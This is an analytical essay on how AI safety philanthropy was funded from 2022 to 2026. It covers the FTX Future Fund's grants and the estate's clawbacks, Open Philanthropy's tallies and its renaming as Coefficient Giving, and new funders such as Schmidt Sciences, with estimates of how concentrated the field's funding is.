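McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June 2022 and about $32 million from February to August. The lower figure matches the fund's own. McAleese describes both amounts as donated, but the fund's June figure counts grants it had made or promised, whether or not it had paid them. McAleese warns that the $32 million could be too high if the fund never paid many of the grants.

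*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from late July 2022, includes these larger grants for AI safety and related work:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | $5,000,000 | Elicit, a research assistant built on a language model |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,000,000 | The LessWrong forum, events and an office for EA organisations |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1,500,000 | Theory of AI alignment |
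| Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn human values |
| Sergey Levine, Berkeley | $600,000 | Risks of deception and persuasion by AI |
| ML Safety Scholars | $490,000 | A summer course for up to 100 students |

Ought's grant alone was a quarter of the $20 million. It fits the category only loosely, since Elicit is a general research tool. The fund argued that building Elicit would help researchers learn to supervise AI systems by checking each step of the systems' work.

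The public list was far from complete. Its 112 entries total about $91 million, while the fund had reported $132 million a month earlier. The entries that describe AI safety work total about $13 million, or $15 million with Lightcone, compared with $20 million in the June update.

The list omits the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, although FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Lightcone received about $4 million, twice the amount listed. If later versions of the list had similar gaps, McAleese's $32 million could include too little for some recipients as well as too much for others.

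### Which grants the estate could reclaim

When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing its estate can try to recover payments it made before the filing and use the money to repay its creditors. McAleese left out grants made after 1 August 2022 because many recipients had to return donations made after 11 August, three months before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

Grants made more than 90 days before FTX's bankruptcy filing were not necessarily safe from recovery. US law sets a 90-day limit for recovering most ordinary payments to creditors, but a two-year limit for transfers connected with fraud. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year limit.

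Effective Ventures paid the largest known settlement well before August. It was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. The two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*. The British charity paid $4,246,503 of this, according to a statement by the UK's charity regulator that appears in *Habryka's quick takes*, so the American charity paid about $22.5 million.

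More than half of the money covered by this settlement had probably gone to the Centre for Effective Altruism, for which the fund's list shows a $13.9 million grant to run conferences, student groups and online resources. Most tallies class such work as building the EA movement, so it would be wrong to subtract the settlement from the $32 million for AI safety.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, announced that it too had settled and returned all of its FTX money. The fund's list shows $100,000 for BERI's staff and $155,000 for an AI competition it was to administer.

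Lightcone had already spent almost all of its money when FTX collapsed, according to its head, Oliver Habryka. It offered the FTX estate about $700,000, which one commenter calculated as 17.5 cents on the dollar. The estate rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and filed a complaint for about $5 million. That sum included a $1 million deposit that FTX had paid on Lightcone's behalf, which Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. Three of the six transfers in the complaint took place before August, the earliest on 3 March.

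Commenters disagreed about whether charities should have to repay money they had spent in good faith. Habryka thought Congress should extend a 1998 law that protects some gifts by individuals so that it also covered gifts by companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the law doesn't protect gifts a donor made with intent to defraud creditors. The commenter also argued that the charity had at least got some use from the money, while FTX's victims had got nothing from the donation.

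In October 2023, the estate was still seeking information from the Center for AI Safety and asked the court for a subpoena after the nonprofit refused a voluntary request. The payments to the nonprofit ran from May to September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*, so they too fell on both sides of McAleese's cut-off.

### Who replaced the money

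Other donors covered some of the losses, but some of their money went to settlements and existing liabilities rather than new work. Effective Ventures paid its settlement partly with unspent FTX money and partly with gifts from other donors, who knew about and supported this use. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to pay for a settlement, and SFF gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing liabilities.

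Repayments create a new kind of double counting. Suppose FTX gave a charity $1 million, which the charity spent on research, and Tallinn later gave the charity $1 million, which it used to repay the FTX estate. The two donors' records add up to $2 million for AI safety, but researchers received only $1 million, and Tallinn ultimately paid for it. Under the narrow test, the EA-linked share would be 50% based on these records, but the true share is zero.

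The collapse also left some organisations more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* quotes the charity's accounts, which list individual donations and Open Philanthropy's grants as its main sources of income.

### How the loss changed the share

The Future Fund had been on course to rival Open Philanthropy as a funder of AI safety. It committed about $32 million to the field in its first five months, a rate of about $77 million a year. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023.

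When the field loses an EA-linked funder, Open Philanthropy's share of total funding rises because the total shrinks while its grants stay the same, but the EA-linked share falls because the lost money is subtracted from both EA-linked funding and the total. Donors outside EA then supply a larger percentage of the total, even though they give the same amount as before.

Published figures allow a rough test. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy gave $46 million in 2023, SFF gave $30 million and the LTFF gave $4.3 million. The figures for 2022 are less certain. Good Ventures lists two grants for AI risk in March 2022, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and $1.4 million for a computing cluster, so Open Philanthropy gave at least $14.7 million that year. SFF gave at most $23 million, its total for 2019 to 2022.

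The table is based on three assumptions: Open Philanthropy gave between $14.7 million and $46 million in 2022, the LTFF gave the same amount in both years, and donors outside EA gave $10 million a year. The last column shows what the 2023 figures would have been if the Future Fund had survived and given another $32 million.

| Share of AI safety philanthropy | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 with the Future Fund |
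|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy alone | 18% to 50% | 51% | 38% |
| EA-linked, narrow test | 61% to 89% | 56% | 67% |
| EA-linked, wide test | 84% to 91% | 89% | 92% |

The fund's loss therefore made the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy than it would otherwise have been. It is less certain that Open Philanthropy's share rose from 2022 to 2023. If Open Philanthropy gave more than $48 million in 2022 and SFF gave very little, Open Philanthropy's share was already above 51% that year.

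The fall in the narrow share is more certain, because it appears across the whole range for 2022. Holding the LTFF constant may understate the fall. The LTFF paid out $12.16 million for all causes in the period covered by its April 2023 report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). If two-thirds of that went to AI safety, as McAleese estimates for 2023, the amount was about $8.1 million, though some of it may fall outside 2022.

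Clawbacks can also change the shares for 2022 retroactively. Suppose Open Philanthropy gave $46 million that year, SFF gave $23 million, and all funders together gave about $115 million, including the Future Fund's $32 million. Open Philanthropy's share would be 40%. If recipients eventually returned all of the Future Fund's money, the total would fall to about $83 million and Open Philanthropy's share would rise to 55%.

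Tallinn filled much of the gap through SFF, which gave more to AI safety in 2023 than in the previous four years combined. He counts as EA-linked only under the wide test, so under the narrow test the field's second-largest funder was now outside EA.

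## 2023 and 2024: the count after FTX

The main count of funding in the years after FTX collapsed is McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, published in July 2023 and updated in January 2025. McAleese wrote it to help people find money for AI safety work, which may be why it focuses on large funders with public grant lists.

### How McAleese built the tally

Using the existential-risk definition, McAleese added up the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF, the FTX Future Fund and the LTFF. With the Future Fund gone, three funders remained in 2023:

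| Funder | AI safety grants in 2023 | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | about $46 million | 57% |
| SFF | about $30 million | 37% |
| LTFF | about $4.3 million | 5% |

The EA-linked share of this money is 63% under the narrow test and 100% under the wide test. All three funders count as EA-linked under the wide test, so that share would be 100% whatever amounts they gave.

Counting the LTFF differently would change Open Philanthropy's share little. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, nearly half of the $6.67 million the LTFF granted that year. McAleese subtracts such grants from Open Philanthropy's total. Crediting Open Philanthropy with the part that went to AI safety would raise its share from 57% to 60%. If all of the LTFF's grants were for AI safety, instead of the two-thirds McAleese assumed, Open Philanthropy's share would fall from 57% to 56%.

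SFF's total matters more. In mid-2023, SFF was on course to give $30 million to $42 million to all causes that year. If it gave $42 million, all to AI safety, Open Philanthropy supplied just under half of the three funders' money.

McAleese calls the totals conservative because they leave out some donors, and estimates separately what some of those donors give. The estimates for AI safety are about $1 million a year from members of Giving What We Can and at least another $1 million from other individuals. The first is based on the $22.7 million that members gave to all charities in 2021, about a tenth of which went to causes focused on the long-term future. Adding both amounts would lower Open Philanthropy's share by only about one percentage point, and some of the members' money is already counted in the LTFF's figure. The estimates for companies and universities are much larger, but most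 of that money is not philanthropy.

### New grantmakers and old donors

Five new grantmakers appeared in 2023, which might suggest that the field was becoming less dependent on its main donors. Four of them planned to give a total of $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year. Lightspeed Grants, run by Lightcone Infrastructure, planned to give $5 million, Manifund's regranting programme $2 million, and the Foresight Institute's AI Safety Fund $1 million to $1.2 million. The rest was to come from Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support charities that help other charities, in any cause. The fifth, the Nonlinear Network, let people apply to several AI safety funders at once.

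More than half of the planned money came from Lightspeed, whose main donor was Jaan Tallinn, so McAleese includes its grants in SFF's total. It is unclear how much of the remaining money was new. Manifund and Foresight together planned to give at most $3.2 million. Even if all of that went to AI safety and came from donors with no ties to EA, it would have reduced Open Philanthropy's share from 57% to 55%.

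The newcomers did show how many people wanted funding. Lightspeed received about 600 applications and the Nonlinear Network about 500. In September 2023 the LTFF reported that it was short of $450,000 a month for the next six months, partly because Open Philanthropy had changed how it funded the LTFF. The two organisations wanted to be more independent of each other, so Open Philanthropy replaced its direct funding with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. This change does not affect the narrow share, since Open Philanthropy's matching money and donations to the LTFF both count as EA-linked.

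Open Philanthropy was short of staff. In September 2023 only one of its grantmakers worked mainly on technical AI safety. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the organisation had looked for a senior outside hire with experience in the field and failed to find one. It had also been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy's share in these years was therefore probably lower than if money had been the only limit.

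By late 2024 some new donors had begun making larger grants, including the Navigation Fund, which is funded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. But new donors did not always choose grants independently. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* advised anyone planning to give $250,000 a year or more to contact Open Philanthropy, and gifts made on Open Philanthropy's advice would pass the middle test.

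### What Open Philanthropy gave in 2024

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. The lowest comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, for which Thomas Barnes spent a few hours in October 2024 going through the organisation's grant database. Barnes selected the grants listed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed those for policy work, and sorted the rest by research area, usually from the grant's name alone.

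The technical grants came to $28 million for the year so far. About 68% of this money paid for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Barnes worried that such tests would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. Excluding evaluations, technical funding seemed to have fallen by 83% in two years, from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

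Open Philanthropy's figures suggest a smaller fall. Berger reported in March 2025 that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024 and spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks. If the $50 million included the benchmarks, other technical research received about $25 million, more than twice Barnes's projection. The fall since 2022 would then be about 60%.

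Barnes's figure for benchmarks, by contrast, was close to Berger's $25 million. It was about $19 million by October, or $23 million over a full year at the same pace. Most of what the database missed seems to have been other kinds of technical work. The comparison is rough, because Barnes and Berger may have defined technical research differently.

The 2022 shares calculated above assumed that Open Philanthropy gave at most $46 million that year, but Barnes found $62.1 million even without counting policy and evaluations. With the other assumptions unchanged, Open Philanthropy supplied 47% to 57% of AI safety philanthropy in 2022, compared with 51% in 2023, so its share may not have risen after FTX collapsed. The narrow EA-linked share still fell, from at least 75% to 56%. McAleese's estimate of $46 million for 2023 is probably also too low, since Barnes found almost as much that year without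 those categories.

McAleese's January 2025 update gives the 2024 amounts only in a chart and a spreadsheet. An online index entry for the overview lists $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024. The figure is plausible but unconfirmed, because the entry labels it "Total Funding Raised", an odd name for grants. In an earlier table, a reader of the overview had projected $80 million from past giving. McAleese expected the LTFF to spend a little over $5 million on AI safety in 2024.

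The highest figure comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organisation wrote that in 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and supporting the groups that bring them into the field). It has more than doubled its annual commitments since then.

### Why the totals differ

Most of the gap between $28 million and $168 million arises because the sources counted different kinds of work. The table shows the steps from Barnes's figure to the organisation's own in three stages, on the assumption that Berger's $50 million is part of the $168 million.

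| What the figure includes | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|
| Technical grants in the database by October (Barnes) | $28 million |
| The same, continued at that pace to December | $34 million |
| All commitments to technical research (Berger) | $50 million |
| Security and field-building as well (Coefficient Giving) | $168 million |

The last step adds $118 million, or 84% of the gap. Barnes did not intend to count this work, so the $28 million covers only part of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety. McAleese's $63.6 million is higher because it covers more kinds of work and a longer period, but it still depends on what Open Philanthropy had published by January 2025.

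Open Philanthropy sorts its grants by the programme that made them, and many AI safety grants do not appear under AI. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* describes two grants from May 2024, totalling $2,381,609, for MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers. They are in the category "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", along with a grant for students and professionals working on AI safety in Cambridge. Anyone who selects only "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", as Barnes did, will miss these grants.

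The same category also contains grants that are only partly about AI. One is $15.2 million for Longview's running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024*. Coefficient Giving did not specify whether its $168 million includes this grant. If it does, 9% of the total went to advising donors, some of whom give to other causes, rather than to safety work.

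Barnes removed policy grants, while McAleese counted at least some work that Open Philanthropy treats as policy. The largest example McAleese gives for 2023 is $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which tracks and forecasts progress in AI. Berger describes Epoch's work under the AI governance and policy team. That grant was 15% of McAleese's 2023 total for Open Philanthropy, so including or excluding policy grants can change the total a lot. Coefficient Giving does not mention policy in its description of the $168 million. If the figure excludes policy grants, the organisation's full 2024 total for AI safety was higher.

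Open Philanthropy often publishes a grant months after deciding to make it, and sometimes changes the amount afterwards. According to its page *Cambridge AI Safety Hub*, it updated the amount of that grant in May 2025, four months after McAleese's last update. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* thought the database might be missing up to half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants for catastrophic risks.

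A few missing grants can change a year's total substantially, because Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant is $1.67 million, more than six times the median. Late publication also makes the latest year's total look low compared with earlier years, whose lists are more complete. This probably explains part of the fall that Barnes found in 2024.

**Unpublished grants and other donors' money.** Berger confirmed that the database generally leaves out money that Open Philanthropy directed from donors other than Good Ventures, partly because Open Philanthropy did not want to take credit for their giving. These donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, across all causes. Berger warned that the database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work and that Open Philanthropy might abandon it.

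The share for AI safety could be higher or lower than 15%. By late 2024 Open Philanthropy had, in about a year, helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, though not all of it was for AI. The donors turned down most of its recommendations, so the recommendations would have been a poor guide to their giving. If other donors supplied 15% of the AI safety money, adding their share to McAleese's $63.6 million would give about $75 million, still less than half of $168 million.

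**Multi-year commitments** explain little of the gap, because McAleese and Open Philanthropy both count the full value of a grant at the start. They matter more when counting yearly spending. If the commitments in the $168 million lasted two years on average, they paid for about $84 million of work a year. Comparing Open Philanthropy's commitments with those of a funder that makes one-year grants would then overstate Open Philanthropy's share of the field's yearly spending, even if both funders' records were complete.

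### How far to trust a share from public databases

Public databases give a minimum for how much Open Philanthropy granted, but not for its share of funding. They miss some of its grants, which lowers its apparent share, but they also miss gifts from other donors, which raises it.

For 2024, we can work out which error was probably larger. If SFF again gave $30 million to AI safety and the LTFF gave $5 million, then Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' money was 65%, based on its published figure of $63.6 million. The amount other donors gave is unknown, but in 2023 Longview was aware of very roughly $20 million to $100 million in additional donations that might reach the field in 2024. The table shows Open Philanthropy's share for different amounts given by other donors.

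| Open Philanthropy's total | Others gave nothing | Others gave $20 million | Others gave $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $63.6 million | 65% | 54% | 32% |
| $168 million | 83% | 75% | 55% |

The three databases alone put Open Philanthropy's share at 65%. If the $168 million is right, the true share is somewhere in the bottom row. The databases understate it if other donors gave less than about $57 million and overstate it if they gave more. An understatement is more likely, since $57 million is nearly twice what SFF gave in 2023, but Longview's range is wide enough to allow either. The $168 million may also include some work that McAleese would not count as AI safety, which would lower the $57 million threshold.

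Under the wide test, the three databases give an EA-linked share of 100%. Any error must therefore be an overestimate, which would occur if any donor outside EA gave money. With $168 million from Open Philanthropy and $100 million from donors with no EA ties, the wide share would be 67%.

The narrow test is the hardest to settle because it excludes other donors' money that Open Philanthropy directs. In the databases, the narrow share for 2024 is 70%. If all of the $168 million came from Good Ventures, other donors would have needed to give about $46 million to bring the true share down to 70%. If 15% of it came from donors whom Open Philanthropy advised, $9 million would have been enough.

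## 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving and takes in outside donors

Open Philanthropy's share of the field was hard to calculate in 2024 because it also advised other donors, and those donors gave twice as much in 2025. On 18 November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving to show that it now worked with many donors, not only Good Ventures.

### The new name and the new funds

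According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the organisation had worked for most of its history mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, and many outsiders thought the two were the same. Coefficient Giving also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, that its old name had led some journalists to mistake it for part of OpenAI and some potential grantees to mistake it for the Open Society Foundations. "Open" also recalled the early years, when staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which became impractical as the organisation grew.

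When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes into funds that outside donors could join. In early October 2025, it still described its AI safety work with other donors as mostly advising them on their own giving, not pooling their money. Less than seven weeks later, donors could contribute to its Navigating Transformative AI Fund.

This change makes it harder to compare grants across years. Each fund now publishes its own list of featured grants, which replaces the single central database, and names only the donors who agree to be named. The organisation also split its old capacity-building programme, which paid for training new AI safety researchers, between the AI fund and a general catastrophic risks fund. Some of the apparent growth from the old AI programme to the new AI fund therefore comes from relabelling.

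Coefficient Giving also offered free advice to anyone planning to give away large sums. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), it had no firm minimum but invited donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. Its typical threshold had been $1 million in March 2025. Donors who didn't want to join a fund could get a custom list of grants to choose from, or help setting up a way to give. The team that worked with them grew from two people to ten during 2025.

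Coefficient Giving still chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and it expected Good Ventures to give more. It answered "Nope" to its own question of whether its relationship with EA had changed, and it planned to keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was more guarded in September 2026. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the EA label had "a lot of baggage", although the goal of using reason and evidence to help others was still central to the organisation's work.

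The new name is therefore no reason to reclassify Good Ventures' money. The new donors' money is harder to classify. Tuna told the Associated Press, in an interview that The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried, that most of the new donors were not part of the EA community.

### How much the outside donors gave

Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that in 2024, donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million on its recommendation or through its funds. The figure for 2025 was over $200 million, out of total giving of over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

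| All causes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Donors other than Good Ventures | over $100 million | over $200 million |
| Total giving | about $670 million | over $1 billion |
| Outside donors' share | about 15% | about 20% |

The 2024 total is inferred from the organisation's statement that its giving grew by over 50% in 2025. It fits the 15% that Berger reported for 2024. On these figures, Good Ventures' own giving rose from about $570 million to about $800 million, so it still paid for roughly 70% of the increase in the organisation's total giving.

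The organisation raised some of the outside money in one year to spend in later years. Berger described the 15% as a share of the funds the organisation "raised or directed". By March 2025 its Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning in poorer countries, had raised $104 million to spend over four years. If the organisation counted those pledges in full in 2024, they could make up most of that year's outside money, although Good Ventures also contributed to the fund.

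### How much of it went to AI safety

The $200 million covers every cause, and AI safety probably received a small part of it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors gave more than $300 million over the two years to November 2025, mostly for global health. If "mostly" means just over half, a little under $150 million was left for AI safety, biosecurity, animal welfare, economic growth and all other causes.

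The two best-documented funds, neither of which works on AI safety, may have taken a large part of the total. The lead exposure fund eventually raised over $125 million from a dozen partners, and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress, launched with $120 million. If all $245 million had come from outside donors within the two years, only about $55 million would have been left for other causes. The actual amount was larger, because Good Ventures supplied some of the lead exposure fund's money.

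In October 2025, the organisation was advising more than 20 AI safety donors. As a low estimate, if 20 of them each gave $250,000 a year, the total would be $5 million a year. If a few gave tens of millions each, the total could be well over $50 million. The published figures are consistent with anything in that range.

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 but did not break the total down by donor. If outside donors supplied 20% of it, as they did across all causes, they gave about $70 million. But the $351 million may not include gifts that donors made directly on the organisation's advice.

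### What "a concentrated share" might mean

Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy but gave no percentage. In the same article, it put philanthropy for climate change at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI safety philanthropy of roughly $450 million to $750 million in 2024.

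The organisation later reported committing $168 million to AI safety that year, which is 22% of the top of that range and 37% of the bottom. Its share was 55% to 83% in the calculations above for 2024, which used the same $168 million.

The two results are hard to reconcile. With $30 million from SFF and $5 million from the LTFF, as assumed earlier, the three funders gave $203 million. Other donors would have had to give at least $247 million to reach the bottom of the range. Longview could account for roughly $30 million of that at most, since it directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders.

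The organisation may have counted more kinds of work in the climate comparison, or the $168 million may leave out its policy grants. The comparison is also very rough, and a ratio of 40 instead of 20 would lower the total to between $225 million and $375 million. The comparison is weaker evidence than lists of actual grants, but it suggests that those lists could be missing a lot of money from other donors.

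### Ceilings and matches

Coefficient Giving's approach to reducing funding concentration relies partly on the limits that many grantees set on money from a single source. Once a grantee reaches its limit, Good Ventures can give more only if another funder does too. Coefficient Giving calls this an implicit match, in which $1 from another funder allows Good Ventures to give about $1 more.

Suppose a research group accepts at most 50% of its budget from Good Ventures, which is willing to give it up to $3 million.

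| Other donors give | Good Ventures can give | Group's budget | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $2 million | 50% |
| $2 million | $2 million | $4 million | 50% |
| $3 million | $3 million | $6 million | 50% |
| $5 million | $3 million | $8 million | 38% |

Until Good Ventures has given $3 million, the most it wants to give, each dollar from another donor adds two dollars to the group's budget, and Good Ventures' share doesn't fall. After that, other donors' gifts are no longer matched, so Good Ventures' share falls as they give more. A successful match therefore increases the field's funding before it reduces the field's dependence on one fortune.

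A lower ceiling reduces the match. If the ceiling is a fraction *c* of the budget, each outside dollar unlocks *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) dollars from Good Ventures. This is $1 at a ceiling of 50% and 67 cents at 40%.

The organisation has also occasionally offered formal 1:1 matches, which can reduce Good Ventures' share of a grantee's budget when that share has no ceiling. If a group gets $4 million from Good Ventures and $1 million from others, Good Ventures supplies 80% of its budget. If others then give $2 million more and Good Ventures matches it, Good Ventures' share falls to $6 million out of $9 million, or 67%.

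Not every group in the field can have such a ceiling. If every group took at most half its money from Good Ventures, Good Ventures would supply at most half of the field's money, but most estimates for 2023 and 2024 are higher.

Partly because of the ceilings, Coefficient Giving believed it could usually offer outside donors AI safety grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as the next grants Good Ventures would make. It was recruiting donors when it published this estimate, so it had a reason to be optimistic. A 1:1 match could account for a factor of two at most, and only if Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its matching dollar on something of little value. Much of the claimed advantage must therefore come from good projects that Good Ventures declined to fund. Good Ventures may now be declining fewer of them, since Berger wrote in a forum comment that it had become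 open, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work.

A group can also meet its ceiling with money that is still linked to EA. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among its main supporters. SFF's money is EA-linked under the wide test. CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, so some of its support for FAR.AI may have originally come from Good Ventures.

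### How to count an outside donor's dollar

A donor who gives through Coefficient Giving, or on its advice, but has no other tie to EA counts as EA-linked under the middle test but not the narrow one. Suppose Good Ventures gives $60 million to AI safety, donors whose only tie to EA is Coefficient Giving's advice give $20 million, and unconnected donors give another $20 million. The advised donors would add 20 percentage points to the EA-linked share under the middle test and none under the narrow one.

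| How the advised $20 million is treated | EA-linked money | Total | EA-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow test | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |
| Middle test | $80 million | $100 million | 80% |
| Missing from the records | $60 million | $80 million | 75% |

The last row shows the result of relying on the organisation's grant records, which have generally left out other donors' money. This result is too high for the narrow test and too low for the middle one. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only public grants for Coefficient Giving but credits Longview with the money it directed. Its tally can therefore include a donor's gift that Longview recommended but omit one that Coefficient Giving recommended.

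The case for the narrow test is that the money still belongs to the donor, who can refuse a recommendation or stop giving. Berger wrote that the organisation's partners had different preferences and limits, and that it would do them a disservice to treat their dollars as interchangeable. The recommendations also differ by partner, depending on where each partner's additional money would make the most difference, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*. A grantee is also safer with two such donors than with one, even if the same adviser introduced both.

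The middle test fits better if the concern is who decides which work gets money. Coefficient Giving wanted other funders partly to correct its own blind spots, and a donor who follows its recommendations is unlikely to do that. The organisation seems to accept this. It welcomed Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund with many donors, because they advised people independently of it.

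Outside money can also replace Good Ventures' money instead of adding to it. Suppose a new donor pays for a $1 million AI safety grant that Good Ventures would otherwise have made, and Good Ventures spends its $1 million on malaria instead. AI safety groups receive the same amount, and Coefficient Giving's staff still chose the grant. The narrow share falls, but the middle share stays the same. Berger said in March 2025 that the organisation did not yet have clear principles for handling this, beyond being open with donors about it.

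The middle test is most convincing for pooled funds, where a donor chooses the cause and Coefficient Giving's staff choose the grants. These funds arguably should pass even the narrow test, which already counts individuals' donations to the LTFF. But the LTFF began inside an organisation devoted to EA, while Coefficient Giving works with many donors and staff from outside the movement. The middle test is less convincing for custom lists, which are partly meant for donors who want to decide on individual grants themselves. A donor who picks one grant out of ten has made much of the decision. If that donor would have made the same gift without advice, calling the money EA-linked overstates the adviser's influence.

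The choice between the tests will matter more if Coefficient Giving attracts the donors it wants. Its goal, according to the job advertisement *Managing Director, Philanthropic Advisory*, is to eventually direct over $1 billion a year from donors other than Good Ventures, with AI safety as a key part of the work. Some of that money could come from Anthropic, whose seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the advised donors in the example above gave $100 million instead of $20 million and nobody else changed their giving, the share would fall from 60% to 33% under the narrow test and rise from 80% to 89% under the middle test.

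## 2023 to 2026: philanthropy from outside effective altruism

From 2023, some of the new money for AI safety came from former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, AI companies, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and large general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. This money didn't come through Coefficient Giving or any other adviser with roots in EA. The funders announced sums from $10 million to $25 billion, but many of these cover several years or several causes, and the funders have published little about how much they have paid.

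### Schmidt Sciences

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to support research in fields such as astrophysics, climate and AI. It has no obvious tie to EA but funds some of the same kinds of work. In February 2025 it chose the first 27 projects for its AI safety programme, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The projects shared $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. The researchers were to develop ways of testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots, so the models would be less likely to cause harm, make errors or be misused.

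This purpose is broader than preventing catastrophe, since a test that catches ordinary errors is useful even to people who think extinction is very unlikely. The recipients also differed in how they saw the danger. Yoshua Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton is known for *AI Snake Oil*, a book sceptical of many claims about AI.

The programme's 2026 call for proposals fits the existential-risk definition better. Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* lists its first aim as understanding and forecasting misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The programme asked applicants to study why models still learn such goals after safety training.

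The $10 million is a firm commitment. A few months after the launch, Schmidt Sciences reported awarding more than $10 million to the 27 projects, though it did not say how much it had paid out.

Schmidt Sciences also funds AI work outside this programme, much of it for purposes other than safety. For its AI2050 fellowships, it asks researchers to imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work towards that outcome. In one round, it offered 25 scholars up to $12 million between them. Adding that round to the safety programme would more than double the total, but little of the extra money would count under the existential-risk definition.

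The safety programme also relied on model access from OpenAI and computing power from the Center for AI Safety, which its $10 million budget doesn't include. Open Philanthropy had granted the Center $4 million in 2023, so EA-linked money may have indirectly supported Schmidt's researchers.

### Grant funds sponsored by AI companies

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund. The fund mainly supports evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers try to make an AI system misbehave.

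Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations as backers alongside the four companies, but does not give the amount each contributed. If all eight gave the same amount, the companies supplied $5 million, Tallinn $1.25 million and the three foundations $3.75 million. Only the foundations' share would be philanthropy from outside EA under every test. Tallinn's share is EA-linked under the wide test, and the companies' share is included only if corporate gifts count as philanthropy.

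The fund spent its money slowly. The Meridian Institute, the nonprofit that first managed it, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over the fund. By then the fund was more than a year and a half old and still had money left, which the Forum planned to spend on narrowly defined research projects.

In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants to universities, graduate students, nonprofits and individuals studying problems such as how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. This work clearly fits the existential-risk definition. McAleese lists the programme in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* but doesn't say whether other donors contributed or how much money reached researchers. McAleese leaves both of these funds out of the main chart, so anyone who relies on it alone will miss up to $20 million from outside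 the main AI safety funds.

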